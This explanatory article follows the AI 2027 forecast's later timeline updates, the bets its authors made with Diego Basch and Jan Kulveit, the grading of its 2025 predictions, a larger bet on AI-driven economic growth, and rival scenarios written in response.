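The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, included new evidence and added two methods that depend less on superexponential growth, because people disagreed so strongly about it. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which the authors preferred, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially, as in the corrected multiplier formula. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

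The full model has more components. Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland again chose a later date than the model gave, to allow for undiscovered mistakes, but he adjusted it less than in 2025 because he and his colleagues had tested the new model more thoroughly.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic, which makes Claude, was advancing AI at about twice the historical pace, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, so reality was five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. A company with such an AI would rather rely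 on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

This time the new model's forecast had been too cautious. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, it had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. A bug had made the old model predict too early a speedup in research from AI, and the new model's prediction now appeared to be too late. Correcting a known error may not bring a forecast closer to the truth when other assumptions are also wrong, though this result does not vindicate the faulty formula.

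METR's report did not persuade everyone that superintelligence was near. Tadepalli (2026) largely endorsed its findings at first but later thought people were reading too much into them, as explained in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. The report was about automating AI research, but many skeptics expect the bottleneck to come after that, for instance in collecting data from other fields. Tadepalli also suspected that Anthropic had sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments, which would mean AI contributed less to the speedup than METR had guessed.

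## Which bets were taken, and did anyone write a rival scenario?

The authors confirmed two bets in the weeks after publication, and both are still open as of December 2026. General searches found no later bets.

Diego Basch, a software entrepreneur, bet that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Each side staked $100, and the judge is Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel. At equal stakes, a side should expect to gain if it has more than a 50% chance of winning. In April 2025 Kokotajlo had reason to like the bet, since he gave a superhuman coder close to a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a year before the deadline. The AI 2027 team took the bet as a group, even though Lifland, whose median was 2030, should have expected to lose.

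Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's forecast from 2021. If the new scenario is at least as accurate as of April 2028, Kulveit pays the authors $800. If it isn't, they pay Kulveit $100. With a probability p of winning, the authors' average gain in dollars is

800p − 100(1 − p) = 900p − 100,

which is positive when p is above 1 in 9, or about 11%. Kulveit needs a chance of more than 8 in 9 to come out ahead.

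In the post where Kokotajlo and colleagues announced the bets, one colleague called the 8:1 odds "criminal" and said they were "basically giving money away to Jan". On the published stakes, that is true only if AI 2027 has less than a 1 in 9 chance of matching the older forecast. The colleague may have thought the chance was that low, given how well the 2021 post had held up, but may also have been joking or have misread which side had staked the $800.

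### Why most offers were the same bet

Most of the other offers depended on an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, and the authors thought that repeating this bet would get boring. Repeating it would also be riskier than betting on unrelated events, and less informative. If the authors accepted ten $100 bets at even odds on unrelated events, each with a 50% chance of success, they would finish within $200 of where they started about two times in three, and readers would get ten separate tests of their judgment. If all ten bets depended on the same explosion, the authors would win or lose $1,000 at once, and readers would learn no more than from a single bet.

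Two people can make a conditional bet about what will happen if there is an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. If there isn't one, the bet is off. Someone who gives an explosion a 5% chance can therefore bet with someone who gives it 60%, because only their views about what would follow matter.

Readers disagreed with the scenario on plenty of points they could have bet on. Max Harms, who mostly liked it, expected several companies to race each other rather than one company to lead, and thought they would release advanced models that the fictional OpenBrain keeps to itself. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the authors had underestimated public anger about AIs that can hack on their own. The authors had forecast that only 4% of people would name AI in Gallup's 2027 polling on the most important problem, and a bet on that figure would be easy to settle. They stood by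 it, pointing out that climate change had just scored 1%.

Payment is a harder problem, because someone who expects an intelligence explosion to end in catastrophe or enormous wealth has little use for $100 afterward. A commenter on Kokotajlo and colleagues' Effective Altruism Forum announcement was open to betting up to $10,000 against short timelines, but acknowledged that this would not work for people certain of doom or utopia soon after AGI, a view the commenter considered extreme. The commenter compared the offer to a bank loan, which suggests that the skeptic would pay first and collect later. There is no sign that Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted.

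The correlation applies to both confirmed bets. In AI 2027, a superhuman coder sets off the intelligence explosion, and the scenario's accuracy depends heavily on whether that explosion comes roughly on time. The authors will probably win both bets if it does, and could easily lose both if it doesn't.

### Basch's bet has turned in the authors' favor

At the start of 2026, even Kokotajlo would have expected to lose his bet with Basch, because his median forecast for Automated Coder, a somewhat easier milestone than the one in the bet, was after the deadline. The AI Futures Project reported that by April this median had moved to about half a year before the deadline.

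The authors' November 2026 forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 leaves Basch in a weak position. To support it, Lifland and colleagues extended several recent trends:

- AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, reaches the required level by the end of 2027 if it keeps improving at the recent pace.
- Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks point to late 2027.
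- Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work point to mid-2028, though the authors warned that people may overestimate this.

All of these dates are before Basch's deadline. But the estimates rely on a short stretch of recent data, much of it from one company, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Kokotajlo gave his current odds in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast episode published on 27 November. He said full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not in 2027", but might come in 2028 or 2029. He put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. The other guest, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, put it at around 20%. Both figures understate each man's chance of a superhuman coder by Basch's deadline, because AI could master coding without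 setting off an intelligence explosion.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, was more cautious than the authors, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Still, he would be surprised if nobody slowed AI down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. On that view, too, Basch will probably lose the bet.

Basch could still win the bet, and $100 from the authors, if AI development is deliberately slowed soon enough. The authors' forecast assumes there won't be a substantial deliberate slowdown, but the published terms of the bet make no exception for one. In their November post, the authors called for such a slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

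Rauch may also have trouble judging the result. The definition of a superhuman coder depends on how many agents a company could run and how fast they would work, and outsiders can't easily check either. The authors' recent forecasts use other milestones, which don't settle whether this one has been met. A company might prefer an AI to all its human researchers even if the AI did not code thirty times faster than its best engineer.

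### Is AI 2027 as accurate as the 2021 forecast?

The best evidence on Kulveit's bet so far comes from the authors themselves. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's first year with events. They estimated how fast each quantity was moving relative to the story, and concluded that progress overall was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of the predictions were:

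| Prediction for 2025 | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Month by which a leading company was worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The benchmark score was the clearest miss. The best score was 72% when the authors made the prediction, and it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Time horizons for coding tasks, however, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the timelines model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. They grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the authors had published, which was drawn incorrectly. Most of the scenario's descriptions of events were also accurate. For instance, AI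 agents that could use a computer appeared in 2025 and struggled to attract many users.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are grouped. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. AI Futures Project averaged over categories instead, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power and would have dominated the result. That choice is reasonable, and it lowered the project's own grade. In July 2026 the project raised its estimate to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data.

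Kulveit's bet ends 36 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, the world would by then have covered about 23 months of the scenario, reaching March 2027, when OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder. At 75%, it would have reached the summer of 2027. In either case, the scenario's later events would not yet have happened when the judges assessed it.

But the pace has not stayed constant. In February the authors graded AI's effect on the speed of research as behind schedule. By November, going by METR's estimates, they put it five months ahead. In AI 2027, AI makes research on software and algorithms 1.9 times faster by the end of 2026. The 1.7 they derived from METR's report is lower but more impressive, because it covers all AI progress, including progress from additional computing power. If research now accelerates as they expect, the scenario could be close to schedule again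 by April 2028.

The 2021 post sets a high standard. Kokotajlo went through it year by year in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had predicted that text predictors would give way to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing, and then to agents, all at about the right times. He had also predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. His largest miss was predicting a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate ideological camps, and he had expected new chip factories to open much sooner than they did. He admitted that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years, which is one reason to doubt that he can do it again.

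Kokotajlo thought AI 2027 was in one respect the easier forecast because it extended fewer years into the future. But it includes more technological transitions, such as an intelligence explosion, so there are more chances for it to be wrong.

The published terms include no rule for weighing these differences. Collier credited the 2021 post with predicting American restrictions on chip exports to China, even though it placed them in 2024 and they came in 2022. An equally lenient judge could forgive AI 2027 for dates that were off by a year. A stricter judge could count every missed date, and AI 2027 contains many more dates and figures than the older post.

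The judges will be "some subset" of Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the top three AI systems at the time. The announcement left open who would choose the subset and what would happen if its members disagreed. Mowshowitz has some connection to the scenario, because AI Futures Project thanked him for reviewing it before publication.

### A much larger bet on economic growth

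The sums are small. The authors pay $200 if they lose both bets, and Basch and Kulveit have $900 at risk between them. In August 2026 another group bet $60,000 against $240,000 on whether AI would cause explosive economic growth. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US economic output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. Otherwise, the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win. The break-even probability is 60,000 / 300,000, or 20%.

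That bet also has much more precise terms. The parties chose an official data series, ruled out rebounds from a recession and agreed on how to handle a figure close to 15%. They also specified that AI systems don't count as people, even if the government ever includes them in the population. But neither side has put its money in escrow, so each is relying on the other's reputation.

### The prize for rival scenarios

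*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025), published three days after AI 2027, describes a future without superhuman AI before the end of the decade. It keeps most of AI 2027's technical assumptions but changes the politics. A stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests slow the growth in computing power and delay the intelligence explosion until the 2030s. Yitz did not consider this the most likely future and wanted only to show that the outcome in AI 2027 was not inevitable.

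The authors were delighted that someone had used their scenario as a starting point, and agreed that events could go this way. They said such shocks were part of the reason their medians were later than 2027. If a crash, a war and serious unrest each have a 30% chance, a story made up of the most likely events would include none of them. Yet if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The chance of all three, as in Yitz's story, is under 3%. In practice a war over Taiwan would probably also crash the market, which makes it more likely that all three happen and somewhat more likely that none do.

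This reply concedes little, because Yitz had not challenged the authors' view of the technology. Titotal, who criticized the timelines model, departed much further from that view in *Slopworld 2035*, a scenario from the same spring. In it, AI remains worse than human experts and does damage because people trust it with work it can't do well. It is unclear whether titotal entered the scenario for the prize.

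Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* responded to Alexander's stated hope that the scenario would be concrete enough to make people object and write their own. Lunt thought the scenario's predictions were "way off" and cared more about putting a different set on record before 2027 than about persuading anyone. Nothing indicates that this was a prize entry either. David Abecassis also wrote an alternative branch of AI 2027, which the authors linked from their website, but he had contributed ideas to the project early on, so he was hardly a rival.

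No record of a $2,500 payment for any of these scenarios has turned up, nor has a list of entries or a deadline. On the About page, Kokotajlo and colleagues promised the money to anyone who wrote a scenario of high enough quality, but on the front page they wrote of prizes for the "best" ones, which sounds more like a contest. In September 2026, almost a year and a half after the announcement, the front page still described the prizes as a plan.
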